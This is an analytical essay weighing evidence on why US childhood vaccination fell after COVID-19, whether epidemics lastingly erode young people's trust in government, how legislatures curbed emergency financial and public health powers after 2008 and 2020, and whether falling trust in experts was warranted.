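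The American outbreaks fit this pattern. The surge began in West Texas in January 2025, in a Mennonite community where many children had been unvaccinated long before COVID-19. HealthDay's *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says* (2026) reports that the latest outbreaks have also taken hold in places with low vaccination, and that unvaccinated travellers have more chances to bring measles home because there is more of it abroad. But coverage has fallen more widely since the pandemic. In a 2025 study of 2,066 American counties, Ensheng Dong and colleagues found that MMR coverage had fallen in 78 per cent of them.

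Canada lost its measles elimination status a year before the United States. *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026) notes that the UK and Spain have also lost theirs. In CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status*, the immunologist Dawn Bowdish says Canadian leaders had supported vaccination more consistently than American ones. She blames disruption to health care, misinformation and loose exemption rules in some provinces.

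### Missed appointments

In 2020 many parents put off routine doctor's visits because clinics had closed or they feared infection. This best explains the first part of the fall in vaccination coverage. Worldwide, coverage dropped and then recovered as services reopened, which we wouldn't expect if parents everywhere had turned against vaccines. However, the global average is weak evidence about American opinion, because many of the children who miss vaccines live in countries at war or with too few clinics, and their parents may never have had a chance to refuse.

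Missed appointments explain less of the later fall in vaccination coverage in the United States. The children who started kindergarten in 2025 were mostly due their first MMR dose in 2021, when visits were still disrupted, but they had about four years to catch up. Missed appointments also don't explain why more parents asked for exemptions. If disruption were still the main problem, coverage should rise again as children born after the pandemic reach school.

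### Did attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines spread to other vaccines?

The best evidence that attitudes spread comes from Kristin Lunz Trujillo and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly surveyed the same American adults during the pandemic. They found that people's views on COVID-19 vaccines affected their views on vaccines in general, their plans to get a flu shot and their opinions of vaccines still in development. People on the political left and those who had received at least two COVID-19 doses became more favourable to vaccines, while people on the right and the unvaccinated became less favourable.

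Flu vaccination diverged similarly. Richard Leuchter and colleagues found that, after COVID-19 vaccines arrived, flu vaccination rose among adults in American states with high COVID-19 vaccine uptake and fell in those with low uptake. Low-uptake states also tended to vote Republican and differed in other ways. Still, these changes come much closer to showing spillover than a survey in which people who dislike one vaccine also dislike another.

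Opposite movements like these can leave the average almost unchanged, or even raise it. In the Harvard poll, the share of adults who thought childhood vaccines were "very safe" was 54 per cent in 2019, 70 per cent in 2022, 63 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent in 2026. The share rose between 2019 and 2022, when it should have fallen if distrust of COVID-19 vaccines had simply spread to all vaccines. Pew found that 88 per cent of Americans thought the benefits of MMR outweighed its risks in both 2019 and 2023.

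Support for school vaccination requirements did fall over the same four years, from 82 to 70 per cent. Among Republicans it fell from 79 to 57 per cent, while among Democrats it barely changed. Many Republicans therefore seem to have come to oppose the requirements without deciding that the MMR vaccine was dangerous.

Other polls suggest that people came to care less about childhood vaccination. Gallup found that the share who called it extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated fell from 58 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in 2024, and from 52 to 26 per cent among Republicans. Parents might still think the MMR vaccine is safe but be less willing to take time off work for a child's second dose.

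National polls can also miss changes among the people who most affect coverage. A fall of 2.8 points requires only about three families in a hundred to behave differently, which would be hard to detect in a poll of 2,205 adults, many of whom have no young children. KFF (2026) reports that about one parent in six had skipped or delayed at least one routine childhood vaccine, and that younger parents and Republicans were more likely to have done so. *1-in-6 parents reject vaccine recommendations* (2025) reports that, in the underlying survey of 2,716 parents, 67 per cent of those who had skipped or delayed a vaccine named side effects as a major reason and 53 per cent a lack of trust in vaccine safety.

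These parents were also about twice as likely as others to believe, or lean towards believing, false claims about measles and COVID-19 vaccines. This would be expected if distrust had spread from one vaccine to the other or if these parents had distrusted all vaccines since before 2020, and we can't tell which from KFF's survey.

### Did COVID-19 vaccine mandates make it worse?

People who are forced to take one vaccine may resent it and refuse another. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016) tested this in a German experiment with imaginary diseases. When the first vaccine was compulsory, participants who already disliked vaccination were 39 per cent less likely to choose a second, voluntary one. Their decisions affected no one's health, so the size of the effect may differ in real life.

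Evidence from real mandates is weaker. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared American states and reported that people in states that had mandated COVID-19 vaccination were later less likely to get boosters and flu vaccines than people in states that had banned such mandates. Jack Fitzgerald re-examined their data and found that uptake was higher in the mandate states. This dispute leaves little support for the claim that mandates reduced later vaccination, and neither analysis was about MMR.

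England's experience also counts against this explanation. Its government required COVID-19 vaccination for care home workers but not for the general public, yet MMR coverage fell by about as much as in the United States. Mandates may have hardened some Americans' opposition to school requirements, but a similar decline could evidently happen without broad mandates.

### Party and state law

Party explains Americans' attitudes toward vaccines better than it explains their vaccination rates. In 2026, 65 per cent of Republicans supported reducing the childhood vaccine schedule, compared with 18 per cent of Democrats. But KFF found that large majorities in both parties still think MMR and polio vaccines are safe. Vaccine exemptions rose in 41 states and Washington, D.C. in 2025–26, so the increase was not confined to Republican states.

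It is also hard to separate the effect of party from spillover, because party strongly influenced whether people took a COVID-19 vaccine. A Republican who refused it and later delayed her son's MMR vaccine may have followed politicians she trusted both times. Or she may have refused the COVID-19 vaccine for her own reasons, then read a lot about side effects and come to doubt MMR too. The kindergarten figures would be the same in both cases.

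State law also affects how easily parents can act on their doubts. The Independent's *US childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record* (2025) reports that 15.4 per cent of kindergartners in Idaho had an exemption in 2024–25, compared with fewer than 0.5 per cent in Connecticut. Connecticut stopped granting new religious exemptions in 2021, whereas Idaho lets parents opt out for almost any reason. Parents in the two states may well hold different opinions, but those in Connecticut have far fewer ways to act on any doubts. The national medical exemption rate has stayed at about 0.2 per cent for a decade, so growing illness does not explain the rise in exemptions.

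### Federal vaccine policy since 2025

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the government's expert vaccine advisory committee and chose their replacements. On 5 January 2026 the CDC reduced its list of diseases that all children should be vaccinated against from 17 to 11. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public trust in CDC wanes in wake of vaccine schedule changes* lists hepatitis A and B, rotavirus and influenza among the diseases removed. A court blocked the change, but in August President Trump signed an executive order calling for a similar schedule, according to PhillyVoice's *Childhood vaccine exemptions rose to record high last school year, CDC says* (2026).

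These changes came too late to cause most of the fall in coverage. The children in the 2024–25 figures started kindergarten before Kennedy took office, and MMR coverage had already fallen 2.7 of the 2.8 points by then. The paediatrician James Campbell told CBS News, in *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low*, that the root cause was chaos and confusion in vaccine recommendations over "the last year or so". That confusion may help explain the latest jump in exemptions, but not the previous five years of decline.

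Federal policy may nevertheless be changing what parents believe. In 2025, about four in ten thought spacing out vaccines was healthier for children (Medical Economics, 2025). By the autumn of 2026, KFF found that about half did, although medical organisations say research does not support the idea. Trump's order had recommended splitting MMR into three vaccines given at separate visits. Parents could have become more doubtful for other reasons, but the president's support for spacing out vaccines gave them a new reason to believe in it.

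The advice could also reduce vaccination among parents who have no objection to vaccines. Separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines are not available in the United States, and health authorities say it would take years to introduce them. Parents who wait for them leave their children unprotected in the meantime. Even if the separate vaccines arrive, parents will have to attend three appointments instead of one, and some will miss the second or third.

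Kindergarten records will be slow to show the effects of the new advice. Children normally get their first hepatitis B dose within a day of birth, so babies whose parents declined it in 2026 won't appear in the school figures until about 2031.

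## Do crises lower trust for life among those who were young at the time?

Trust in many governments rose in early 2020 and had fallen back within two years, but some researchers expect the pandemic to affect young adults for much longer. In a July 2020 announcement for the University of Sussex, *Young people's trust in government damaged long-term by COVID-19*, Vowles (2020) wrote that Generation Z would probably have less faith in elections and governments for the rest of their lives. The prediction came from a study of earlier epidemics, many of them in poor countries, but the study only partly supports it.

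### Why young adults might be different

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that political attitudes form in early adulthood and then last. *Mishandled public health and other disasters erode young people's trust in politicians* (City St George's, 2022) traces it to the sociologist Theodore Newcomb, who studied students at Bennington College in the United States in the 1930s. Decades later, they still held the political beliefs they had adopted as undergraduates. In 1989 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin defined the impressionable period as ages 18 to 25.

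One explanation is that young adults have few earlier opinions of government to weigh against a crisis. A 50-year-old woman who is furious about how her government handles an epidemic has also seen it handle other things well, and may return to her old opinion after a few years. Her 20-year-old son may be no angrier, but he is paying attention to the government for the first time, so his anger may become his lasting view of it.

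To separate the effect of an epidemic from ordinary differences between younger and older people, researchers can use a difference-in-differences comparison between age groups. Suppose country A had a severe cholera epidemic in 1995 and country B did not. In 2010, 44 per cent of people in A who were 18 to 25 during the epidemic trust the government, compared with 50 per cent of older people. In B, the figures for the same groups are 49 and 51 per cent. Trust is 6 points lower in the younger group in A and 2 points lower in B, so the estimated effect of living through the epidemic when young is a loss of 4 points.

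### Epidemics and trust in government

Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024), in *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, made this kind of comparison for about 750,000 people in 142 countries. They took answers about trust from the Gallup World Polls of 2006 to 2018 and figures on epidemics since 1970 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. They measured each person's exposure as the share of the country's population affected by epidemics, averaged over the years when that person was 18 to 25.

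The table shows how many percentage points lower each attitude was among people with the highest exposure than among people with none. The last column uses a stricter model that compares people only with others interviewed in the same country and year.

| | Average level (%) | Preferred model | Strictest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in national government | 50 | −5.1 | −1.6 |
| Approval of the country's leader | 51 | −6.2 | −1.9 |
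| Confidence in honest elections | 51 | −7.2 | −3.8 |

Eichengreen and colleagues explain that the strictest estimates are smaller because people of all ages in a country had lived through the same epidemics, so these estimates capture only the extra effect on those who were young. But the hypothesis is about this extra effect, so the last column is probably the better guide.

The highest exposure was 0.032, which is what someone would have if a single epidemic affected about a quarter of the population during those eight years. Very few people had exposure close to that. More than half of the respondents had none, and the average was about 0.002. At the average, the preferred model implies a loss of confidence in the government of only 0.3 points.

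The effect also faded. It was up to four times larger than the overall average among people aged 26 to 35, but had nearly disappeared among those aged 36 to 45, typically 19 years after the epidemic. The loss of trust therefore lasted a long time, but not for life. By then most countries had changed leaders, so these people were distrusting politicians who had nothing to do with the epidemic. This is close to what Easton meant by a loss of diffuse support.

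In a separate analysis of outbreaks since 2000, young people's trust at first fell by about as much as everyone else's, but older people's trust recovered and young people's did not. An early survey that finds no larger drop among the young is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

The damage also depended on the government's strength. The highest exposure lowered confidence in the national government by about 13 points more under weak governments, those with below-average unity, popular support and strength in parliament, than under stronger ones, where it had no clear effect. Government strength made no clear difference to approval of leaders. The economists had no records of how governments had handled past epidemics, so they relied on evidence that stronger governments had responded faster to COVID-19. If they are right, young people lose trust when a government handles an epidemic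 badly, and an epidemic need not harm a government's reputation.

### Scientists, but not science

A companion paper, *Revenge of the experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021), used the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. The next table again compares people with the highest exposure at ages 18 to 25 with people who had none.

| | Difference in percentage points |
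|---|---|
| Trusts scientists | −11 |
| Trusts science | +1* |
| Trusts doctors and nurses | +5* |
| Thinks vaccines are safe | −15 |
| Thinks vaccines are effective | −8 |
| Has had children vaccinated | −4 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

People who lived through a severe epidemic were more doubtful about scientists' honesty but still thought science was valuable. The economists suggest that scientists disagree in public during an epidemic, and that people who don't know how research works mistake this for bias or dishonesty. They had no data on what scientists said in past epidemics. But they found a loss of about 14 points among people who had learned about science only at primary school or not at all, and no clear loss among those who had studied it at secondary school. This fits their explanation, although people with little schooling also tend to be poorer and to live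 where epidemics do more damage.

The vaccination result is the closest this research comes to showing lower compliance, because parents reported whether their children had received a vaccine. Distrust of scientists probably doesn't explain all of it. The vaccine questions cover only about 30,000 people, and in a sample of that size from the same survey, trust in scientists was only about 5 points lower, not 11. But belief in vaccine safety was 15 points lower. Some parents may have come to doubt vaccines for another reason, such as a badly run vaccination campaign during the epidemic.

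The two papers also differ on health care. In the Gallup data, people exposed to epidemics when young have less confidence in the health system, while the Wellcome data show no clear change in their trust in hospitals and clinics.

### Do these epidemics resemble COVID-19?

EM-DAT includes an outbreak if at least 10 people died, at least 100 were affected, or the government declared an emergency or asked for international help. "Affected" people are those who needed immediate assistance, such as medical treatment, food or shelter. The entry for SARS in China in 2002 lists 6,652 affected people, out of well over a billion, so a student in Beijing who spent weeks confined to campus because of SARS would count as almost unexposed. The entry for an epidemic in Burundi in 2000 lists 730,691, or about one in nine people in the country.

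This makes it hard to place COVID-19 on the same scale. Britain had recorded more than 20 million cases by the end of 2022. Averaged over eight years, that is nearly 4 per cent of the population a year, more than the highest exposure in either paper. But most of those people recovered at home without emergency help, so far fewer would count under EM-DAT's definition. The measure also leaves out restrictions, though many young adults suffered more from closed universities and lost jobs than from the disease.

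Both papers rely on the most severe epidemics. In the Wellcome data, having lived through an epidemic made no difference to trust in scientists when mild and severe epidemics were counted alike. The loss was clear in poorer countries, but the estimate for richer ones is too imprecise to be useful because they had few serious outbreaks. Eichengreen and colleagues question how well their results apply to COVID-19, which was global and spread when most people used social media, but they note that the results also hold for epidemics that struck several countries. In the Gallup data, the loss of political trust was concentrated in democracies, which makes the findings somewhat more relevant to Europe and North America.

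The effects of age are also hard to separate from those of birth year. In a single survey from 2018, everyone aged 40 was born in about 1978, so a difference between them and 30-year-olds could come from their age or from when they were born. Both papers remove differences common to an age group or birth year across countries, and allow for steady age trends within each country. Something else could still have affected the same generation in the same country, such as a collapse in schooling, though the results held after controlling for recessions, riots and revolutions.

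The fading effect in the Gallup data is ambiguous for the same reason. Respondents aged 36 to 45 were young between about 1979 and 2007, and those aged 26 to 35 between about 1989 and 2017. The older group may have recovered its trust over time, or it may have lived through epidemics that did less political damage.

### Growing up in a recession

Research on recessions is closer to the experience of rich countries. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo (2014) found that Americans whose region had a severe recession when they were 18 to 25 were more likely than those who grew up in other regions to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, and more in favour of government redistribution. The effects lasted for many years, and they found similar ones in a survey of 37 countries.

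These are not measures of trust, since someone who graduates into a recession may want the government to do more while thinking badly of the people who run it. A 2009 version of the study also reported less confidence in public institutions, but the summary of the published version doesn't mention that finding.

Recessions may also explain part of the effect of epidemics. In the Gallup data, people with the highest exposure later had incomes about 5 per cent lower and were 3 percentage points less likely to be in work. Generous support for young workers might therefore protect trust even when the disease is severe.

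After the 2008 financial crisis, older Europeans lost more trust than the young. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because it compares only the initial loss, and the hypothesis is about whose trust recovers.

### Do attitudes settle before 18?

la Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer (2025), in *Socialized to (Dis)trust*, followed Dutch schoolchildren and adults between 2018 and 2022, and asked whether changes in their trust lasted. Suppose a man rates politicians at 7 out of 10 one year and at 5 the next. If he has changed his mind for good, his third answer should be near 5. If he has a settled level of trust and was only reacting to the news, it should move back towards 7.

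Among children who were 12 to 14 when they joined the study, changes in trust tended to last for four of the five institutions, including politicians and the police. Trust had mostly settled by ages 16 to 19, and among adults aged 20 and over it had settled for all five, even though trust in politicians swung widely during the pandemic. The researchers interpret their results as support for the impressionable-years hypothesis but suggest that the important years come before 18. If so, trust may have changed more permanently among people who were at secondary school in 2020 than among university students.

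The evidence for older teenagers is thin. The 16 to 19 group included only 194 people, and its results became less clear when the researchers replaced the 2021 survey with the 2022 survey. Three surveys over a few years also can't show whether a small change lasts for twenty years. Eichengreen and colleagues found no clear effect from epidemics experienced between ages 10 and 17, and the largest effect from those experienced between 16 and 23.

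### People who were 18 to 25 in 2020

At first, some young adults' trust in government rose during the pandemic, much as older people's did. Canberra Daily reports on an Australian study that had followed more than a thousand people since they started secondary school. Their trust in government had been falling for years, but it rose when the pandemic came. They were 27 by then, just outside the usual age range.

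Other early surveys give mixed results on age and trust. In *Determinant Factors in Personal Decision-Making to Adopt COVID-19 Prevention Measures in Chile*, 64 per cent of people aged 18 to 30 had little confidence in official information about the pandemic, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 31 to 45 and 57 per cent of the oldest group. In Switzerland, *Acceptance of Public Health Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that younger people trusted science slightly more than older people did, but trusted public health institutions less.

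More recent surveys find considerable distrust among young adults, but they do not establish that the pandemic caused it. The Irish Examiner's *Generation shift shows trust in democracy eroding among young Europeans* reports that more than a quarter of those born in the 1990s have no trust in their government. But they turned 18 between 2008 and 2017, so many were also at an impressionable age during the euro crisis.

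In the United States, GenForward's *Many U.S. Young Adults Do Not Trust Political Institutions* (2026) suggests that young people's distrust in late 2025 came from perceived corruption, poorer social services and the conduct of immigration officers. Federal spending cuts may have added to it. The Partnership for Public Service found that about 60 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 had felt the effects of those cuts or knew someone who had, compared with 33 per cent of those aged 65 or older.

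Edelman's *COVID Is Still Happening for Young Adults* blames the pandemic for young people's loss of trust. In the public relations firm's 2025 survey, nearly 70 per cent of 18- to 34-year-olds said COVID-19 guidelines had disrupted their lives at least moderately, but people can find rules disruptive without losing trust in those who made them. The recent fall in American childhood vaccination is also weak evidence about this generation, because most parents of today's kindergartners were already over 25 in 2020.

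### When a proper test will be possible

People who were 18 to 25 in 2020 were born between about 1995 and 2002. The youngest will not turn 26 until 2028, so events such as the inflation of 2022 also fall within their impressionable years. Between 2028 and 2030, the whole group will be aged 26 to 35, the ages at which earlier epidemics had their largest effect, so surveys from those years could provide the first good test. Researchers will have to wait until about 2038 to 2040, when everyone in the group will be between 36 and 45, to find out whether the effect fades as it did before.

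Even then, researchers will have no unexposed country for comparison. The Gallup study removes anything that people born in the same year have in common worldwide, so it would miss a loss of trust that was equally large everywhere. Researchers will have to compare places that differed in, for example, pandemic deaths, the length of university closures or how well the government coped. The best data will come from panels that began before 2020, because they can show whether trust recovered among people who were 40 at the time but not among those who were 20. If the gap between the two groups is also wider where the government coped badly, the pandemic will be a much more convincing explanation than the other events these young people have lived through.

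## Did legislatures take emergency powers away after the crises?

Congress limited the powers of several financial agencies after 2008, and between a third and a half of US states limited those of governors or health officials after 2020. If voters turn against an emergency response, their representatives may reduce officials' legal powers, and the next response will be weaker even if everyone is willing to cooperate. The financial limits had a serious test in March 2020, but there is much less evidence about the public health ones.

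### What Congress changed after 2008

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932, lets the Fed lend to borrowers other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In the 1930s it made 123 such loans, worth $1.5 million in total, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer. In November 2008 its lending under the section reached $710 billion. Most of this supported whole markets, but the Fed also rescued individual companies, such as the insurer AIG. Borrowers repaid everything with interest, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* describes the crisis as a turning point in the Fed's public image and its relations with Congress, arguably because of this lending.

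The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the Fed keep supporting markets but stopped it from rescuing single firms. A lending programme must now be open to a broad class of borrowers, which the Fed has defined as at least five. The Treasury secretary must approve it first. The Fed must hold enough security to protect taxpayers from losses, and it can't lend to insolvent companies.

Congress limited two other agencies. In October 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had guaranteed new bank debt and large business accounts. Dodd-Frank required Congress to approve any new guarantee of bank debt and barred such a programme from covering deposits. The Treasury had used money meant for managing the dollar's exchange rate to guarantee money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. Within weeks, Congress banned the Treasury from doing this again,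 in the law that paid for the bank bailout.

Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*, warn that it is usually too late to add emergency powers once a crisis has begun. All three were senior government lawyers during the financial crisis and helped justify using these powers. Walker (2016), in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*, concludes that the limits on these powers left the financial system much more vulnerable than before.

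Dodd-Frank also created a new way to wind up large failing financial companies. Ben Bernanke, who had led the Fed through the crisis, said this made the Fed's power to rescue firms like AIG unnecessary.

### How far did the limits bind in 2020?

The limits hardly slowed the Fed's first response to the pandemic. It announced three lending programmes on 17 and 18 March 2020, all with the Treasury's approval, and had six by the end of the month. The Treasury promised to absorb the first losses where borrowers couldn't offer enough security. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020) notes that taxpayers would still have paid for those losses, so it is unclear how much the Treasury's promise protected taxpayers.

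| Power used in 2008 | Later limit | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed lending to whole markets | Treasury approval and enough security | Treasury approved it and covered first losses |
| Fed rescue of a single firm | Banned | No comparable case |
| FDIC guarantees of bank debt and large accounts | Approval by Congress, no deposits | Congress approved them in advance and allowed some deposits |
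| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | Banned | Congress lifted the ban temporarily |

Congress restored the two guarantee powers in the CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. Neither agency used them. The Act also provided at least $454 billion to back Fed lending to businesses, states and cities.

Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020*, argues that the Act suspended another limit without saying so. Since 2010, lending under section 13(3) has had to provide "liquidity to the financial system", which in his view rules out most lending to ordinary companies. Congress funded that kind of lending but described it in the existing legal wording. He thinks Congress probably kept the wording partly to avoid drawing attention to the Fed's new role, and that this made it harder for the public to hold anyone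 accountable.

The programmes that Congress funded bought about $40.5 billion of loans and other debt, or 2 per cent of what they could have bought, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021). Large companies still benefited, because investors started lending again once they knew the Fed was ready to step in. Small businesses don't sell bonds, so a programme could help them only by lending. The one meant for them bought $16.5 billion of loans out of a possible $600 billion. The Treasury and the Fed had themselves chosen the strict terms that kept many struggling firms out.

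The Treasury's veto mattered most when these programmes were due to expire. On 19 November 2020, about two weeks after Trump lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ordered the Fed to close them by the end of the year. The Fed objected publicly but could not extend them without his approval, a requirement that did not exist before 2010. In December Congress banned the programmes from making new loans.

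Walker's fear did not come true in 2020, although Congress had to act quickly to restore some of the lost powers. It managed this because both parties were alarmed, and the Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0. A more divided Congress might have taken too long. The ban on rescuing single firms remains largely untested, because no company like AIG came close to collapse.

### How many states limited public health powers?

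Counts of states that limited emergency powers range from 16 to 25, depending on the definition of a limit. The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University tracked legislation in every state from January 2021 to 20 May 2022. Its *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* covers laws that shorten emergencies or emergency orders, let the legislature end them, or restrict what an order may contain. By this definition, 21 states had new limits on state officials in force. In 14 of them, the limits applied to the governor and both state and local health officials.

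A broader count by the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) found 65 laws limiting emergency authority in 25 states. The extra states probably had laws that affected only local officials or had not yet taken effect. A Kaiser Health News review, republished by Medical Xpress (2021), had the lowest count, finding that at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation.

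Legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health powers, but only 191 became law. Twelve states passed 17 laws that strengthened public health powers. The pace then slowed. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) found only 12 new laws limiting officials' authority and four strengthening it between May 2022 and October 2023, a period about as long as the first.

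Bills against school vaccination requirements passed even less often. In early 2023, Briggs and colleagues tracked 196 bills on these requirements and on who may give vaccines. Only 11 passed, and eight of those let more health workers, such as pharmacists, give vaccines. The other three removed or banned requirements, including Tennessee's rule that home-schooled children must be vaccinated.

### Kansas and North Dakota

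Kansas moved power from the governor to the counties. In June 2020 its legislature let counties adopt weaker rules than the governor's, and a 2021 law confirmed that power. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) notes that no other state gives counties this power. If the governor now orders everyone to wear masks in shops, a county can replace her order with one that makes masks optional there.

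Kansas Governor Laura Kelly required masks in July 2020, but most counties opted out. By August, 24 of the state's 105 counties had a mask mandate. Miriam Van Dyke and colleagues at the CDC and the state health department compared counties with and without mandates. From early July to late August, new daily cases per 100,000 people fell from 17 to 16 in counties with mandates and rose from 6 to 12 in the others.

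This comparison is some of the best evidence that such a limit did harm, but it doesn't show how much. Counties with mandates were more urban, had more cases to begin with, and often had other restrictions. The comparison also ended before the much larger autumn wave. People in counties that rejected the mandate might have ignored it if the state had imposed it, so it may have helped them less than the comparison suggests.

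North Dakota instead moved power from appointed officials to elected ones. Its health officers used to issue some orders themselves but now need elected officials to approve them. This change alone would not have stopped the state's mask order of November 2020, because the governor, Doug Burgum, supported it. But in 2021 legislators overrode his veto and banned state officials from ordering masks. A future governor and health officer who want a mask order will have to persuade the legislature, which normally meets only every other year.

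### Did the strictest states pass the limits?

These laws do not appear to have been more common in states with harsher restrictions, as would be expected if they were a reaction to those restrictions. Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) names ten states that limited their governors in the first half of 2021: Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, Montana, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah. According to *Following the Science*, 42 of the 50 governors issued stay-at-home orders in spring 2020. Seven of those 42 states are on the list, compared with three of the eight states without an order (Arkansas, North Dakota and Utah).

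States with milder rules in spring 2020 were therefore no less likely to pass limits. This test is crude because it ignores mask orders and other later measures. Iowa and South Dakota are also exceptions. They never ordered people to stay at home, and the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021) found that they were the only two states where nobody had introduced a bill to limit state officials' powers that year.

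Party control fits somewhat better. The ten states include eight of the about 30 with Republican legislatures and two of the 18 with Democratic ones. With so few states, the difference could be due to chance. Six of the eight Republican legislatures were limiting a governor of their own party, so Republican opposition to Democratic governors doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The two Democratic cases also look different in kind. While Governor Andrew Cuomo was facing several scandals, New York's legislators took back extra powers they had given him a year earlier. In New Jersey, Governor Phil Murphy agreed to end the public health emergency but kept some of his powers for a few more months.

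It is harder to say whether legislators were following public opinion. Briggs and colleagues blame these laws on a "vocal minority" and well-organised national campaigns, but they belong to a partnership that supports health departments and opposes many of the laws. In May 2021 a small majority of Pennsylvania voters approved constitutional amendments that end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Republican legislators had drafted the amendments and turnout was low, but the result shows that such limits could win a majority in a closely divided state.

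### Threats and departures

Emergency powers are also less useful if experienced officials have left. Julie Ward and colleagues surveyed local health departments and found that 57 per cent had experienced harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. They also counted 222 public health officials nationwide who had left their posts, and 36 per cent of these departures involved reports of harassment. Even some of those officials may have left mainly because of exhaustion or planned retirement.

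The public also became more accepting of harassment. Rachel Topazian and colleagues found that the share of American adults who thought it was justified to threaten health officials over business closures rose from 15 per cent in November 2020 to 21 per cent the following summer. Ordinary staff were leaving too. Jonathon Leider and colleagues found that nearly half of the state and local health agency staff employed in 2017 had left by 2021, though many would have left without a pandemic.

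Most of the harassment and many of the resignations came before the new laws, so the laws can't have caused these departures. More likely, some of the anger that drove officials out also helped to pass the laws. In a later outbreak, the effects of the laws and the departures would be hard to separate, since a slow response might come from weaker powers, inexperienced staff or both.

The recent measles outbreaks aren't a good test of the laws either. Measles is controlled mainly by vaccinating children and keeping infected ones at home, while many of the new limits concern masks, closures and the length of emergencies. Some of the states that passed limits, such as Idaho, also have unusually many children with vaccine exemptions.

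### Disarmament or democratic correction?

Public health lawyers often see the new limits as a backlash that will lead to deaths, because officials need to act before they can prove that a threat is serious. If infections double every four days, they more than triple during a week's wait for a county board to meet. According to an article in The Nation's Health, many of the laws also make it harder for governors or local health officials to protect people from infectious disease.

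On the other reading, elected representatives were doing their job. Many state emergency laws were designed for a short crisis such as a bioterrorist attack, but some governors used them for more than a year. Paul Tucker argues that legislatures should decide in advance what unelected central bankers may do in an emergency, and his reasoning would support some limits here too. According to a Brookings article, Congress was bound to respond once financial agencies had used such exceptional powers, so it is unrealistic to compare Dodd-Frank with a world in which the agencies kept all their old powers.

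Bernanke and two former Treasury secretaries, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, later complained that Congress had weakened powers that had been critical in 2008. The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout* replied that the three wanted their successors to be able to protect financial elites from the consequences of their own misdeeds. People who benefited from the rescue might still oppose another one for this reason, though the objection is little help in judging whether the powers work.

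Each reading fits some laws better than others. A rule that an emergency ends after a month unless the legislature renews it lets officials act at once but makes them justify their actions later. A permanent ban on mask orders removes a measure no matter what the next disease is. Treasury approval of Fed lending is more like the renewal rule, and it caused little delay in March 2020. Congress had to lift the ban on guaranteeing money market funds, which is more like the ban on mask orders.

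A legislature can also limit officials' powers while giving them more resources. In 2021 Indiana's legislators overrode the governor's veto and barred local health orders stricter than the state's unless an elected local body approved them. Two years later they adopted the main recommendations of a public health commission the governor had set up, including a large increase in funding for local health departments. They cut much of that money in 2025. Indiana's health officers now have less power than before the pandemic and fewer resources than the commission wanted.

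## Did falling trust reflect real expert error?

Voters who stopped trusting officials, and legislators who limited officials' powers, may have had good reason. If experts had made serious mistakes, trusting them less was sensible, and persuading people to trust them again could do harm. Governments and inquiries, however, more often treat low trust as a problem in itself. For example, when Baroness Hallett's inquiry reported on Britain's vaccination programme in 2026, she said that governments and health services must "rebuild trust", according to The Doctor's *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out*.

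### When is trust well placed?

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". Her example is the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and no one else. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that nobody can produce trust directly, because the other person decides whether to give it. An institution can only behave well and let people see the evidence.

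In *Trust in Government Redux*, the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022) judges trustworthiness by competence, integrity and impartiality. This table from *The Political Quarterly* shows the four combinations of whether an institution deserves trust and whether people trust it.

| | Institution deserves trust | Institution does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Sceptical trust | Compliant trust |
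| People distrust it | Cynical mistrust | Sceptical mistrust |

"Sceptical" here means judging correctly. A campaign to raise trust in general would turn some cynics into sceptics, but it would also make other people trust institutions that don't deserve it. WAPOR's *In Praise of Skepticism*, which describes Norris's later book, reports her view that people commonly underestimate this risk.

### What would warranted distrust look like?

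If people were judging performance, trust would fall after errors, fall most in the body that made them, and recover as that body improved. But trust should fall little when new evidence overturns a reasonable judgement. An error, meaning a judgement that conflicted with evidence already available, is a reason to doubt the adviser's competence. A misleading statement should reduce trust more than an error does, because it gives listeners reason to doubt the adviser's honesty, and they can no longer take the next statement at face value.

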